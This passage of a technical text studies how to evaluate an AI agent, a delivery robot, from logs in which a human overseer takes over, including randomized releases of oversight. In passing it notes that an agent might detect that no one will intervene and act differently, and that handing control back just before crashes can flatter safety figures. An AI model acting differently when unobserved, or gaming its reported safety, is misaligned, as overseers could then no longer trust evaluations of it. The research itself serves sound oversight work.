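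The calculation also assumes that the overseer will treat the new agent as they treated the old one. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, warn that switching control back and forth adds to the human's mental load and may worsen their decisions in ways that are hard to predict from past data. They train a simulated car in two stages. The first uses recordings of a human driving alone, with a weight of 1 wherever the human would keep control. The second continues training while the human and the machine take turns, to account for changes in the human's behaviour.

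Overlap can fail outside the takeover region too, if the old agent always does the same thing in the same state. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for an algorithm that advises a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people before trial. The judge saw the algorithm's advice in a randomly chosen 948 of 1,891 cases, but the same facts always produced the same advice, so the data could not show how cases would have turned out under different advice. The paper leaves the judge's role unchanged and looks for a scoring rule with the best worst-case result. Its method could safely classify more people as low-risk when new violent offences were given little weight, but kept the existing rule when they were given a lot.

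A similar experiment can measure the benefit of a human-AI team without measuring how the AI performs alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows that randomly providing AI recommendations identifies the difference in losses from errors between people with and without them. No group in the experiment left decisions to the AI alone, so the study can only give bounds for that case.

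### An agent that copies the overseer

The analyst could also evaluate a modified robot that brakes at every blind corner. If it follows the human policy in the takeover region and its own policy elsewhere, its policy is b, the one that produced the log. All the weights are then 1, and the plain average of 0.82 is a valid estimate for the modified robot driving alone. This requires that braking works equally well whether the human or the robot does it, and that the robot has all the information the overseer used. If the overseer listens for footsteps, for example, the robot needs a microphone.

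Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) turn this idea into a learning method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Where the log contains fewer than a chosen number of examples of an action in a state, the new policy copies the logging policy's probability for that action. The method optimises the remaining probabilities. They prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the logging policy.

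Their formulas show why copying helps. Suppose a learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and a discount factor of 0.95. To guarantee with 95% confidence that an unrestricted policy loses at most a tenth of the largest possible value, the log would need about 8 million examples of every move in every square. Copying lets the learner improve the policy where it has enough data, without meeting this requirement everywhere. In practice, the user sets a much lower threshold and accepts a weaker guarantee. Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments on small grids 100,000 times, and the method did better than existing ones on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

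The original method needs the logging policy's probabilities, which are rarely available for a human. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate them from the log, prove a similar guarantee and find little loss of performance. Errors in copying the logging policy can still add up on a long route, as other small gaps in overlap can.

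The main drawback is that the log can never be used to recommend an action the overseer did not take. If proceeding succeeded 90% of the time, a robot that always proceeded would have a value of 0.90, but the best robot that copies the overseer at the corner would still have 0.82. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that this happens even when the log contains many similar actions in similar situations. The software must also work out, at every decision, which actions the logging policy could have taken.

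The estimate describes the modified robot, not the one that proceeds 70% of the time. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Continuous Interventions through Data-Adaptive Strategies*, make a comparable substitution when studying how the concentration of an HIV drug in children's blood affects treatment failure. If the data contain too few similar children with a given concentration, they use the nearest well-represented concentration.

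In simulations, this approach had smaller errors than estimating the original effect, particularly where data were sparse. But Bao and Schomaker measured each method's error against its own target, so the error is smaller partly because the new target is easier to estimate. The substitution may matter little for a child whose metabolism makes a high concentration unrealistic, but the robot can easily proceed at the corner and will do so once nobody stops it.

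### Leaving out the takeover states

Trimming removes states with extreme takeover probabilities from the population the estimate describes. Suppose half the deliveries that used to reach the blind corner now reach a busy crossing, where the overseer takes over on a random 90% of visits.

| Situation | Share of deliveries | Takeover probability | Success with takeover | Success of robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
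| Clear way | 80% | 0 | not observed | 90% |
| Busy crossing | 10% | 0.9 | 60% | 40% |
| Blind corner | 10% | 1 | 50% | 22%, unknown to the analyst |

The robot's value alone is now 0.72 + 0.04 + 0.022 = 0.782. If the analyst leaves out the corner, the value over the remaining deliveries is (0.72 + 0.04)/0.9 = 0.844.

To estimate the effect of takeover, the analyst must also leave out the clear way, where takeovers never happen. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) describes a common rule that keeps only cases with a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9. In this example, the rule keeps only the crossing, where takeover raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 28 points at the corner. If every takeover were certain, as in the original example, the rule would remove all of the data.

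A gradual alternative weights each state by g(s) × (1 − g(s)). *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) notes that this emphasises cases with probabilities near 0.5. A state with a takeover probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, the crossing gets 0.09, and the corner gets zero.

*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* argues that when overlap is poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator. But *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that excluding cases with extreme probabilities changes the target to the effect in the remaining population. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) proposes reporting how abruptly outcomes would have to change in the poorly covered region to overturn a finding from the trimmed data.

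Trimming is most useful when the operator can recognise the remaining cases in advance. For example, if a map shows which routes have no blind corners, the operator can send the robot alone on only those routes, and the trimmed estimate applies to that deployment. The operator cannot do this if the robot discovers corners only on arrival.

### Shifting the probability of takeover

Instead of asking what would happen without takeovers, we can ask what would happen if they were less likely. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, multiplies the odds of a treatment by a number δ. Applied to takeovers, the new probability is

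q(s) = δg(s) / (δg(s) + 1 − g(s))

With δ = 0.1, a takeover probability of 0.9 falls to 0.09/0.19 ≈ 0.47. A probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.91, and a probability of 1 stays at 1.

To estimate the resulting value from single decisions, the analyst weights each logged takeover by q/g = δ/(δg + 1 − g) and each decision to leave the agent in control by (1 − q)/(1 − g) = 1/(δg + 1 − g). With δ = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10. At the corner, where g = 1, the takeover weight is 0.1/0.1 = 1, and the log contains no other decisions. The method doesn't need the overlap assumption because it leaves in place the takeovers that were certain to happen.

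| δ | Takeover probability at the crossing | At the corner | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as logged) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.828 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.812 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.810 |
| No takeovers anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0.782 |

The estimate never falls below 0.81, however small δ becomes, because the overseer still handles every corner. In the original example, where all takeover probabilities are 0 or 1, the estimate is 0.82 for every δ. A plot of the estimate against δ would be flat, which a reader could mistake for evidence that takeovers make no difference.

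Kennedy still requires the other assumptions behind importance sampling, including that takeovers do not depend on anything unrecorded that affects the outcome. This could easily fail at the crossing. If the overseer takes over whenever a child is nearby, and the log does not record children, then the 10% of visits without a takeover are the easy ones, with no child nearby. The takeover probability would appear to be 0.9 only because the log omits the information that the overseer's deterministic rule uses.

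The method also works for repeated decisions. In *Incremental causal effects*, Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) consider it especially useful there because overlap is more likely to fail. A single curve over δ summarises the results for any number of decisions. But the effects of large changes can still be hard to estimate. With δ = 0.1, leaving the robot in control at one crossing has a weight of about 5.3, and these weights multiply to about 16 million over ten crossings in a row.

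Kennedy calls these effects more descriptive than prescriptive because they show how outcomes vary with the amount of treatment but are less useful for recommending the best treatment for each case. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by letting δ vary with a person's characteristics and searching for the values that give the best outcome. The search can include limits, such as a budget or a fairness requirement. For takeovers, this method might recommend fewer interventions at the crossing and more in fog, but it could not change the rule at the corner.

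In a simulation with 1,000 people, where half had a treatment probability below 0.06, the best versions of this method found better policies than standard approaches. The method also did better in a test that combined hospital records of diabetes patients with simulated outcomes. In the simulation, treatment probabilities were small but never zero, so it tested rare treatments rather than impossible ones. The standard methods also searched a different set of policies, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of avoiding the overlap assumption. Zhao and colleagues leave repeated decisions to future work.

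### Small changes to what the overseer does

A modified treatment policy changes the treatment each person received by a fixed rule, such as reducing everyone's exposure to a pesticide by 20%. Small changes often stay within the range of the data, but some people may end up with a combination of treatment and characteristics that nobody in the data had. One response is to leave those people's treatment unchanged. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, object that this changes the policy being evaluated. They keep the original policy, estimate the part of its effect that the data support and bound the rest.

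Like those of Khan and colleagues, their bounds use a slope limit L, but they apply to treatments that vary continuously and compare each unsupported case only with the nearest supported point. Suppose overseers at the corner drive at 3 to 4.5 km/h, and 48% of deliveries succeed at 4.5 km/h. A policy that raised speeds by 20% would change 4 km/h to 4.8 km/h. If the success rate changes by at most 20 percentage points per km/h, it lies between 42% and 54% at 4.8 km/h. If the robot alone would proceed at 10 km/h, the same limit allows any success rate from 0 to 100%.

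Koo and colleagues also assume that the data include every factor that affects both treatment and outcome. In their theory, they treat the well-supported region as known. To calculate reliable confidence intervals, they compare unsupported cases with points slightly inside the region, because almost no data lie exactly on its boundary.

In simulations with 500 to 5,000 records, standard 95% confidence intervals that ignored the gap contained the true value in as few as 60% of runs, and larger samples did not steadily improve this. The new intervals contained it in at least 95% of runs in every reported setting except when L was much too small. Their coverage was 97% with L at half its correct value and 93% with L at a quarter.

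They then applied the method to 259 women in a California study of pesticides and high blood pressure. Reducing all seven pesticide classes together by up to 20% kept at least 97% of cases within the supported region. Reducing only one class, neonicotinoids, by 5% put a quarter of cases outside it, because the women's exposures to several classes were strongly correlated. Standard intervals suggested that reducing neonicotinoids lowered the risk at every level tested. With a moderate slope limit, the new intervals supported this only for reductions below 5%, where the estimated benefit was negligible.

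### Whether the nearby question is enough

The dispute is partly about whether anyone needs the answer to the original question. Kennedy argues that treating everyone or no one is often unrealistic, since doctors rarely apply a treatment indiscriminately. Similarly, an operator who will always keep an overseer at blind corners can plan with the value of the robot and overseer together, and has little use for an estimate of how the robot would perform there alone. Bao and Schomaker propose a substitute target themselves, but caution that changing the intervention typically changes the research question.

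An operator who may remove the overseer needs to know the robot's value without oversight. The original log, even with recorded proposals, is only enough to place that value between 0.75 and 0.89. The value without oversight is known only for the robot that copies the overseer, so to rely on a known value, the operator would have to deploy that robot instead of the current one.

Oversight meant to be permanent can also lapse. Suppose the overseer in the original example misses 2% of corners at random. The robot would then proceed unsupervised in 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.28% of deliveries. With rewards between 0 and 1, the unknown result of proceeding leaves an interval only 0.0028 wide, from about 0.819 to 0.821, and the operator can reasonably ignore this uncertainty. But if a serious collision counts as −100, the interval is about 0.28 wide. The operator would then need to know what happens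 when the robot proceeds, even though the overseer catches 98% of cases.

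## Leaving the agent in control at random

An overseer who misses 2% of corners unintentionally collects the data that the log lacks. In 10,000 deliveries, the robot would meet about 40 corners unsupervised and proceed at about 28 of them. These cases would show how often proceeding succeeds if the lapses were random, but they probably aren't, because overseers get tired at night or look away when a street seems quiet. An operator can produce the same data deliberately through releases, which are occasions when the overseer would normally take over but software leaves the robot in control at random, with a known probability ε.

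The payments company Stripe has a similar problem. It uses machine learning to stop transactions that look fraudulent, so it never finds out whether a stopped payment was fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how adding randomness to the live system lets engineers evaluate the current model correctly and collect unbiased training data for the next one.

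### How releases restore overlap

With releases, the behaviour policy in the takeover region becomes

b(a|s) = (1 − ε)h(a|s) + επ(a|s)

The first term cannot be negative, so b(a|s) is at least επ(a|s). Every action the agent might take therefore has a positive probability of appearing in the log, and the importance weight π(a|s)/b(a|s) is at most 1/ε.

At ε = 0.05, the log records proceeding at 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5% of corners and braking at the other 96.5%. The weights are 0.7/0.035 = 20 for proceeding and 0.3/0.965 ≈ 0.31 for braking, so the weighted average at the corner is again the correct 0.22. In 10,000 deliveries there are about 2,000 corners, and the human leaves the agent in control at about 100 of them. Each time, the chance of success falls from 50% to 22%, which adds about 28 failures in total.

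| ε | Releases | Extra failures | Weight for proceeding | Standard error of the robot's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 6 | 100 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 28 | 20 | 0.0065 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 112 | 5 | 0.0047 |
| 1 (no takeovers) | 2,000 | 560 | 1 | 0.0042 |

At ε = 0.05, a typical 95% interval runs from about 0.751 to 0.777. Without releases, the worst-case bounds were 0.75 and 0.89, and a longer log would not narrow them.

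The contribution of proceeding to the standard error is about 0.028 divided by the square root of the number of extra failures the operator accepts, for any ε and any number of deliveries. A smaller ε over a longer period therefore gives the same precision for the same number of extra failures, and halving this contribution takes four times as many extra failures.

These figures are based on the assumption that braking works equally well whether the robot or the overseer does it. An analyst who doubts this can ignore the takeovers and give every release a weight of 20. The estimate then uses only the robot's own driving at the corner, but its standard error rises from 0.0065 to 0.010.

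Releases also make a reward model useful at the corner, because the log now contains cases that can correct its predictions for proceeding. With a good model, the doubly robust estimator has a standard error of about 0.0063 on either reward scale. Ordinary weighting is no longer biased, but its standard error is about 0.016 if a success counts as 0 and a failure as −1, because most releases that proceed then add a large negative number.

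### What the coin toss requires

The calculation assumes that whether the robot is released depends only on the recorded state and chance. Software should therefore make the random choice instead of the overseer. An overseer asked to release the robot "now and then" will tend to choose quiet moments, which will make the robot look better than it is.

The same happens if the overseer cancels a release after hearing footsteps. An emergency stop may be necessary, but the log should then show both the coin's result and the cancellation. If the overseer cancels 10 of 100 releases, the robot's success rate at the corner is uncertain by 10 percentage points and its overall value by 0.02. (Cancelling after seeing what the robot is about to do is a veto, which needs separate treatment.)

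The log must also record the probability of release each time. An operator might lower ε during training, or use 5% in daylight and 1% at night, which makes the weight for proceeding 20 in daylight and 100 at night. An analyst who knew only the average rate would give the night-time releases too little weight.

Finally, the agent must act as it would have acted without the coin toss. If the robot can detect from a dashboard signal that no one will intervene, it may drive more cautiously, and the data from releases will reflect that caution. Recorded proposals can be used to check for this. If the robot proposes to proceed in 70% of takeovers, it should proceed in about 70% of releases. With 100 releases, the standard error of this comparison is about 4.6 percentage points, so only a large change in behaviour would be detectable.

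### Several risky states in one episode

Suppose every trip on a longer route passes three corners where the overseer always takes over. The operator could instead release the robot independently at each corner with probability ε = 0.05. The robot would then handle all three corners by itself with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or on about one trip in 10,000. That trip's weight could be as high as 1/0.05³ = 8,000. With k corners, the maximum weight is 1/εᵏ.

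Alternatively, the operator could decide at random once, at the start of each trip, with a 5% chance of leaving the robot in control throughout. Any trip the robot might make alone would then be at least 5% as likely to appear in the log as it would be if the robot always drove alone, so no weight would exceed 20. The robot would drive alone from start to finish on about 500 trips.

Both designs involve about 1,500 releases if every trip reaches all three corners. The single coin concentrates them in 500 trips, while separate coins spread them across many more, only about 73 of which have more than one release. Separate coins may be safer if one mistake makes the next more dangerous, but they provide almost no data on how mistakes combine.

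If the recorded state is complete, flipping a separate coin at each corner is more useful than an analyst would expect from the weights. They can use the roughly 500 releases at each corner to estimate what follows from each action there, then chain the three estimates. This fails if something unrecorded, such as a shifted load, carries over from one corner to the next.

When a single coin toss covers the whole trip, the weight must apply to the trip as a whole. If the robot proceeds at all three corners and the overseer never would, the correct weight is 20. Multiplying the weights of the three decisions would give 8,000, because it assumes a separate toss at each corner.

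A single takeover raises the same issue if it lasts many steps. With a new toss for each decision, a robot that makes ten decisions per second would nearly always lose control again after a tenth of a second. One toss should therefore cover at least the whole visit to the takeover region. If proceeding leads to a narrow lane that is missing from the log, the robot will then enter the lane in some releases, and the log will start to include data from there.

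### Where to use the releases

Suppose the operator will accept a certain number of extra failures and wants the most precise estimate in return. Let p(s) be the share of episodes that visit state s and c(s) the extra harm per release there. Let m(s) be the average squared reward from actions only the agent would take, with its other actions counted as zero. For N episodes with one risky state each,

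variance due to the missing actions = (1/N) × Σₛ p(s) m(s)/ε(s)

expected extra harm = N × Σₛ p(s) ε(s) c(s)

Raising ε(s) slightly lowers the variance in proportion to p(s)m(s)/ε(s)² and raises the harm in proportion to p(s)c(s). The benefit per unit of harm is therefore proportional to m(s)/(c(s)ε(s)²). If this ratio were higher in one state than in another, the operator could shift releases towards the first and get a better estimate for the same harm. At the optimum it is equal everywhere, so

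ε(s) is proportional to √(m(s)/c(s))

up to a maximum of 1. For example, suppose half of the visits to blind corners are instead visits to a loading ramp. The robot always takes a line up the ramp that the overseer never takes, and it succeeds 63% of the time compared with the overseer's 70%. The ramp has m = 0.63 and c = 0.07, so the square root is 3. The corner has m = 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and c = 0.28, so the square root is 0.5. The operator should release the robot six times as often at the ramp.

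| Plan | ε at the corner | ε at the ramp | Extra failures in 10,000 deliveries | Variance due to missing actions, times N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 5% | 5% | 17.5 | 1.4 |
| Square-root rule | 2.5% | 15% | 17.5 | 0.7 |

Without costs, this is a standard result for choosing what to sample. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* proves that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the most precise log contains each action in proportion to its probability under the evaluated policy times the square root of its average reward. In that log, the robot would proceed on about 51% of visits to the blind corner, compared with 70% when it drives alone. The estimate would be slightly more precise than one from the robot driving alone, and about 30% of deliveries through the corner would succeed instead of 22%. Even an operator who cared only about precision would therefore have reason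 to keep some takeovers.

The rule requires knowing m(s), which depends partly on the rewards the releases are meant to measure. Tucker and Joachims (2022) show in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* that bad guesses about rewards reduce precision but cause no bias, as long as every missing action still gets a positive probability. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* recommends pulling noisy guesses towards their average before using them.

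Tucker and Joachims also show how to make use of an old log. If a share α of all the data comes from a new logging policy, the weight for each record, old or new, is

π(a|s) / [(1 − α)b_old(a|s) + αb_new(a|s)]

Suppose the operator already has 8,000 deliveries in which takeovers were deterministic and adds 2,000 with ε = 0.25. Over the combined log, the probability of proceeding at a corner is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 3.5%, the same as in 10,000 deliveries with ε = 0.05. Weighting each record only by the policy that produced it would give an estimate of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.764 = 0.753, so most of the original bias would remain. Combining the logs assumes that the streets and the robot did not change between the two sets of deliveries.

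Adding a few well-chosen records can greatly reduce the variance. If the evaluated policy often takes an action that had a one-in-a-million probability at each of 1,000 logged decisions, the corresponding term in the variance is proportional to 1,000,000. Adding a single decision that is certain to use the action cuts that figure to about 1,000. In experiments with article recommendations from Yahoo's front page, Tucker and Joachims added 100 records to 900 existing ones. Their method of choosing the additions usually gave much lower variance than running the evaluated policy for those 100 records or picking articles uniformly at random. The three approaches did about equally well when the old policy had picked articles uniformly.

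For tasks with many steps, *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) chooses the logging policy that minimises variance within a safety limit. In simulations, its method reached the desired accuracy at up to 57.5% lower cost. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) found that a looser safety limit made evaluation more efficient, as the delivery example would suggest. When results for one action also gave information about others, the safety limit reduced precision only slightly. At the blind corner, though, the overseer's braking gives no information about what would happen if the agent proceeded.

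### Trying only the missing actions

Releases can also be used to find a better policy instead of evaluating a fixed one. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that learns the rewards of well-covered actions from an existing log and tries only the others in the real environment. For each new case, the algorithm picks the action with the highest plausible reward. If the log covers that action well, it uses the predicted reward and skips the trial. A second version also skips the trial if the log suggests that an action with at least as high a reward is already available.

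In a simulation with 20 actions, 12 of them well covered, the second version needed about 20% as many real trials as an algorithm that ignored the log. A method that never explored and used only actions in the log found the worst policies at every level of missing coverage. On three classification datasets, the second version again did best, but the first did about as well as the algorithm that ignored the log because there were too few records to learn the covered actions accurately.

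For the delivery robot, such an algorithm would try proceeding at the corner until it was confident that braking was better, then stop trying it. That limits the harm, but the data may be too sparse to estimate the value of a robot that keeps proceeding 70% of the time. To evaluate this robot, the operator could toss the coin only when the robot proposes to proceed. If braking works equally well for robot and overseer, 70 releases would provide the same information as 100. The 28 extra failures would remain, because all of them come from proceeding.

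### Classifiers that withhold answers

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) studies the same gap in software that can decline to answer. An abstaining classifier forms a prediction for every input but sometimes withholds it, for example to let a person decide. An outside evaluator sees only the predictions the classifier reveals. Choe and colleagues want to estimate the counterfactual score, the average score the classifier would get if it could not abstain. One reason they give is that a driver may be inattentive when a car hands back control, so it matters what the car would have done.

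They prove that two conditions identify this score. First, among cases with the same input, whether the classifier abstains must be unrelated to how well its prediction would have scored. Second, the probability of abstaining must never exceed 1 − ε, for some ε above zero. The evaluator then sees some predictions for every kind of input, because of the second condition, and their average score equals the average over all predictions for that input, because of the first. Averaging over inputs gives the counterfactual score.

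The first condition holds if the test data are independent of the training data, because the classifier predicts or abstains without access to the correct answer. Human overseers may see things that the log omits, so a takeover log needs randomization to meet this condition.

Choe and colleagues estimate the score with a doubly robust method. Its bias is at most the product of two typical errors, one in the modelled abstention probability and one in the modelled score, divided by ε. If both errors are 0.05, the limit is 0.0125 at ε = 0.2 and 0.05 at ε = 0.05. An operator who logs the release probability knows it exactly, so this source of bias disappears.

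In their simulation, two classifiers labelled 2,000 points in a square. Each abstained 80% of the time near its own decision boundary and 20% of the time elsewhere. Without abstentions, classifier A would have been right on 86% of the points and classifier B on 74%. On the points they answered, A was still right on 86%, but B was right on 81% because it abstained on many of the points it would have got wrong. The next table shows how often 95% intervals for the difference in accuracy missed the true value in 1,000 repetitions, with the average interval width in brackets.

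| Method | Linear models | Random forest | Ensemble of flexible models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score model only | 100% (0.00) | 64% (0.02) | 91% (0.01) |
| Weighting only | 76% (0.09) | 14% (0.13) | 3% (0.12) |
| Doubly robust | 100% (0.04) | 5% (0.07) | 5% (0.06) |

A valid method's 95% intervals should miss the true value 5% of the time. The doubly robust method's intervals did so with flexible models, and they were about half as wide as those from weighting. The method failed completely with linear models, which could not represent either the abstentions or the scores.

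They also compared image classifiers on 5,000 pictures from the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, using a score that rewards well-calibrated probabilities. They had the hidden predictions, so they could check the results.

| Comparison | True difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, two fixed confidence thresholds for abstaining | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same classifier, two random abstention rules | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
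| Different classifiers, same random rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals contain the true difference, but the first comparison used deterministic abstention, so the data did not identify the scores. Choe and colleagues explain that the method still got the right answer there because the two versions abstained on similar pictures and would have scored about equally well on them. That similarity can't help when evaluators use a takeover log to estimate how one agent would perform alone.

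To test how much randomness the method needs, they varied ε from 0.5 down to 0.1 in the simulation. With flexible models, the intervals stayed valid down to about 0.2, but below that they missed the true value too often. They stress that this limit depends on the problem. The limit may be lower for takeovers with a logged coin toss, since the analyst doesn't have to estimate the release probability.

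Choe and colleagues propose that auditors require a vendor to supply a version of its classifier that reveals at least an agreed share, ε, of the predictions it would otherwise withhold. The vendor could keep the rest of the system secret. They argue that without such a rule, vendors can use abstention to limit their liability. They cite a US investigation of Tesla that, in their account, found 16 incidents in which Autopilot handed control to the driver seconds before a crash, which made the system's safety figures look better.

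Leaving a robot in control at random can cause harm, whereas revealing a withheld label usually does not. If an auditor required ε = 0.2 for the delivery robot, there would be about 112 extra failures in 10,000 deliveries.

### How small the release probability can be

Very rare releases can make the estimate worse than no releases at all. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* gives a probability above which adding an action to the log is sure to reduce the total error (bias and noise combined). With 10,000 deliveries, the threshold is proceeding at 0.5% of corners, or an ε of about 0.7%. Without releases, the estimate is too low by 0.014 and has a typical total error of 0.015. At ε = 1% the typical error falls to 0.012, but at ε = 0.1% it rises to 0.038.

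This does not make a log without releases a good choice, since its error is small only because proceeding almost always fails. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* excludes such solutions from most of its analysis.

Noise can also be hard to recognise. At ε = 1%, the robot would proceed at about 14 corners in 10,000 deliveries and succeed at one or two. In about a quarter of such logs, it would never succeed. The estimate would then be about 0.75 with a reported standard error of only 0.004, much as if there had been no releases. Checking the average weight would not reveal the problem, because it would still be close to 1.

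Doubly robust estimates get worse in the same way. In *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) simulated studies of 500 people in which a treatment had a true effect of 1. Treatment probabilities were always positive, but many were close to 0 or 1 in the scenarios with poor overlap. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated effect.

| Doubly robust estimate | 40% treated, good overlap | 40% treated, poor overlap | 10% treated, good overlap | 10% treated, poor overlap |
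|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.14 | 2.11 | 0.43 | 4.06 |
| Both correct, extreme probabilities trimmed at 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

In the worst case, the error was four times the size of the effect, even though the model of the treatment probabilities was correct. The method is supposed to need only one correct model, but that guarantee applies to very large samples. Yang and colleagues recommend trimming or similar methods when overlap is poor. For takeovers, trimming changes the right answer, as it did with the busy crossing and the blind corner, but it could not do so in their simulation because the treatment had the same effect on everyone.

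An operator might want to let ε fall towards zero as situations become more dangerous. *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025) distinguishes this case from strict overlap, where the probability has a fixed minimum. Roughly, the weights have finite variance if the share of cases with a probability below x shrinks faster than x. Release probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 10% would narrowly fail this test. A fixed minimum keeps the variance finite, and so does reserving very low probabilities for very rare states.

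In theory, a minimum probability also speeds up learning. Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, study how much reward an algorithm loses while it learns which policy in a given set is best. If every action keeps a minimum probability η, no weight exceeds 1/η. Without a minimum, the algorithm must cap large weights, then gradually raise the cap to remove the bias this introduces. For one moderately difficult class of problems, their formulas imply that the total loss over T decisions grows like T^0.43 with a minimum and T^0.5 without one. Over a million decisions, that is about 370 versus 1,000. These figures leave out constants that depend on η, so a very small minimum could cancel the advantage.

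### Whether the information is worth the harm

The obvious objection to releases is that the operator knowingly lets a robot do something an experienced overseer would prevent. Pedestrians at the corner have not agreed to take part, and they gain nothing from a more precise estimate.

The strength of this objection depends on what the operator would do otherwise. Removing the overseer amounts to setting ε to 1, which causes 560 extra failures in every 10,000 deliveries. An operator seriously considering removal could learn from 28 failures that it would be a mistake. An operator who will keep the overseer whatever the result has much less reason to cause any failures.

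The operator can also stop early, but ordinary 95% intervals are unreliable if someone checks them repeatedly and stops when the answer looks clear. Choe and colleagues describe intervals that remain valid in large samples under continuous monitoring and are only moderately wider. To find out whether the robot alone would reach 80%, the operator could probably stop about halfway, after some 14 extra failures.

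Rare disasters are harder to measure. At ε = 0.05 the robot proceeds about 70 times. If none of these cases ends in a collision, the analyst can be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below about 4%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 collision-free cases. Releases are suited to measuring common, tolerable failures such as late deliveries, but they cannot show that a serious accident is very unlikely without exposing many people to the risk.

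One way to reduce the harm is to release the robot only where mistakes are reversible, such as at corners that lead to an empty yard rather than a road. This provides no data on the robot's performance at the other corners. If those corners account for half of all visits and the analyst knows how often the robot would proceed, the range of possible values for the robot still has a width of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.07, half the original width. Assuming the robot does equally well at both kinds of corner would remove this uncertainty, but the operator excluded the dangerous corners because they are different.

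On a test track, the robot can proceed every time, with dummies in place of pedestrians. If its true success rate on the track is 10%, a hundred trials would estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. But, as with a simulator, the trials do not show how real pedestrians would react. The analyst still has to assume that track results carry over to the street or check with a small number of street releases.

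The operator could also start with less risky states, raising the takeover threshold from a risk score of 0.6 to 0.65 for a random share of trips, then to 0.7, and stopping if failures become too frequent. Each step gives direct evidence of how the robot performs at scores up to the new threshold. If its success rate kept falling at the same slow pace, it would still be 65% at a score of 0.7. The operator could not tell from those results that it drops to 22% at the blind corners, which score 0.8.

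## Learning while takeovers become more and more likely

To evaluate one frozen version of the robot, an analyst needs cases where it proceeds at the blind corner. A robot that is still learning needs these cases too, because without them it may never learn that proceeding is a bad idea. But the operator wants takeovers to become as reliable as possible. Several results establish how close to certain takeovers can become before learning or evaluation fails.

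### What Q-learning needs

Q-learning is a standard learning algorithm that keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for each action in each state. The number estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. After each step, the algorithm updates one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × largest Q in the next state]

Here r is the reward, γ discounts later rewards as before, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the entry moves. The update works no matter who chose the action, so the robot can learn about braking when the overseer brakes. But if nobody ever proceeds at the corner, the entry for proceeding keeps its starting value. Suppose all entries start at 0.6. The entry for braking falls to its true value of 0.5, so the robot proposes to proceed at every visit. The overseer brakes each time, so the robot never gets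 the experience that would correct its estimate. If the entries start at 0 instead, the robot learns to brake, which is right in the running example but would be wrong if proceeding succeeded 90% of the time.

The classic guarantee is that the table converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. More recent results give the amount of data needed. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning*, cite a bound on the number of steps that is roughly proportional to

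1 / [μ_min × (1 − γ)⁴ × (permitted error)²]

where μ_min is the share of logged steps taken up by the rarest combination of state and action. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) describes this rarest combination as an information bottleneck. If one combination never occurs, μ_min is zero and the bound is infinite. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes that the log covers every combination.

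Yan and colleagues show that a learner can use a log that covers fewer actions if the logged behaviour is close to the best possible. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from each update, and the penalty is larger for actions with few examples. All value estimates start at zero, so an action that never occurs in the log stays at zero and the learner avoids it. The log then has to cover only what the best policy would do. At the blind corner, where braking is best, the overseer's log is enough for the robot to learn to brake. If proceeding were best, the guarantee would not apply. The method therefore depends on the overseer being right, as does the robot that copies the overseer.

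### Interruptions that stop just short of certainty

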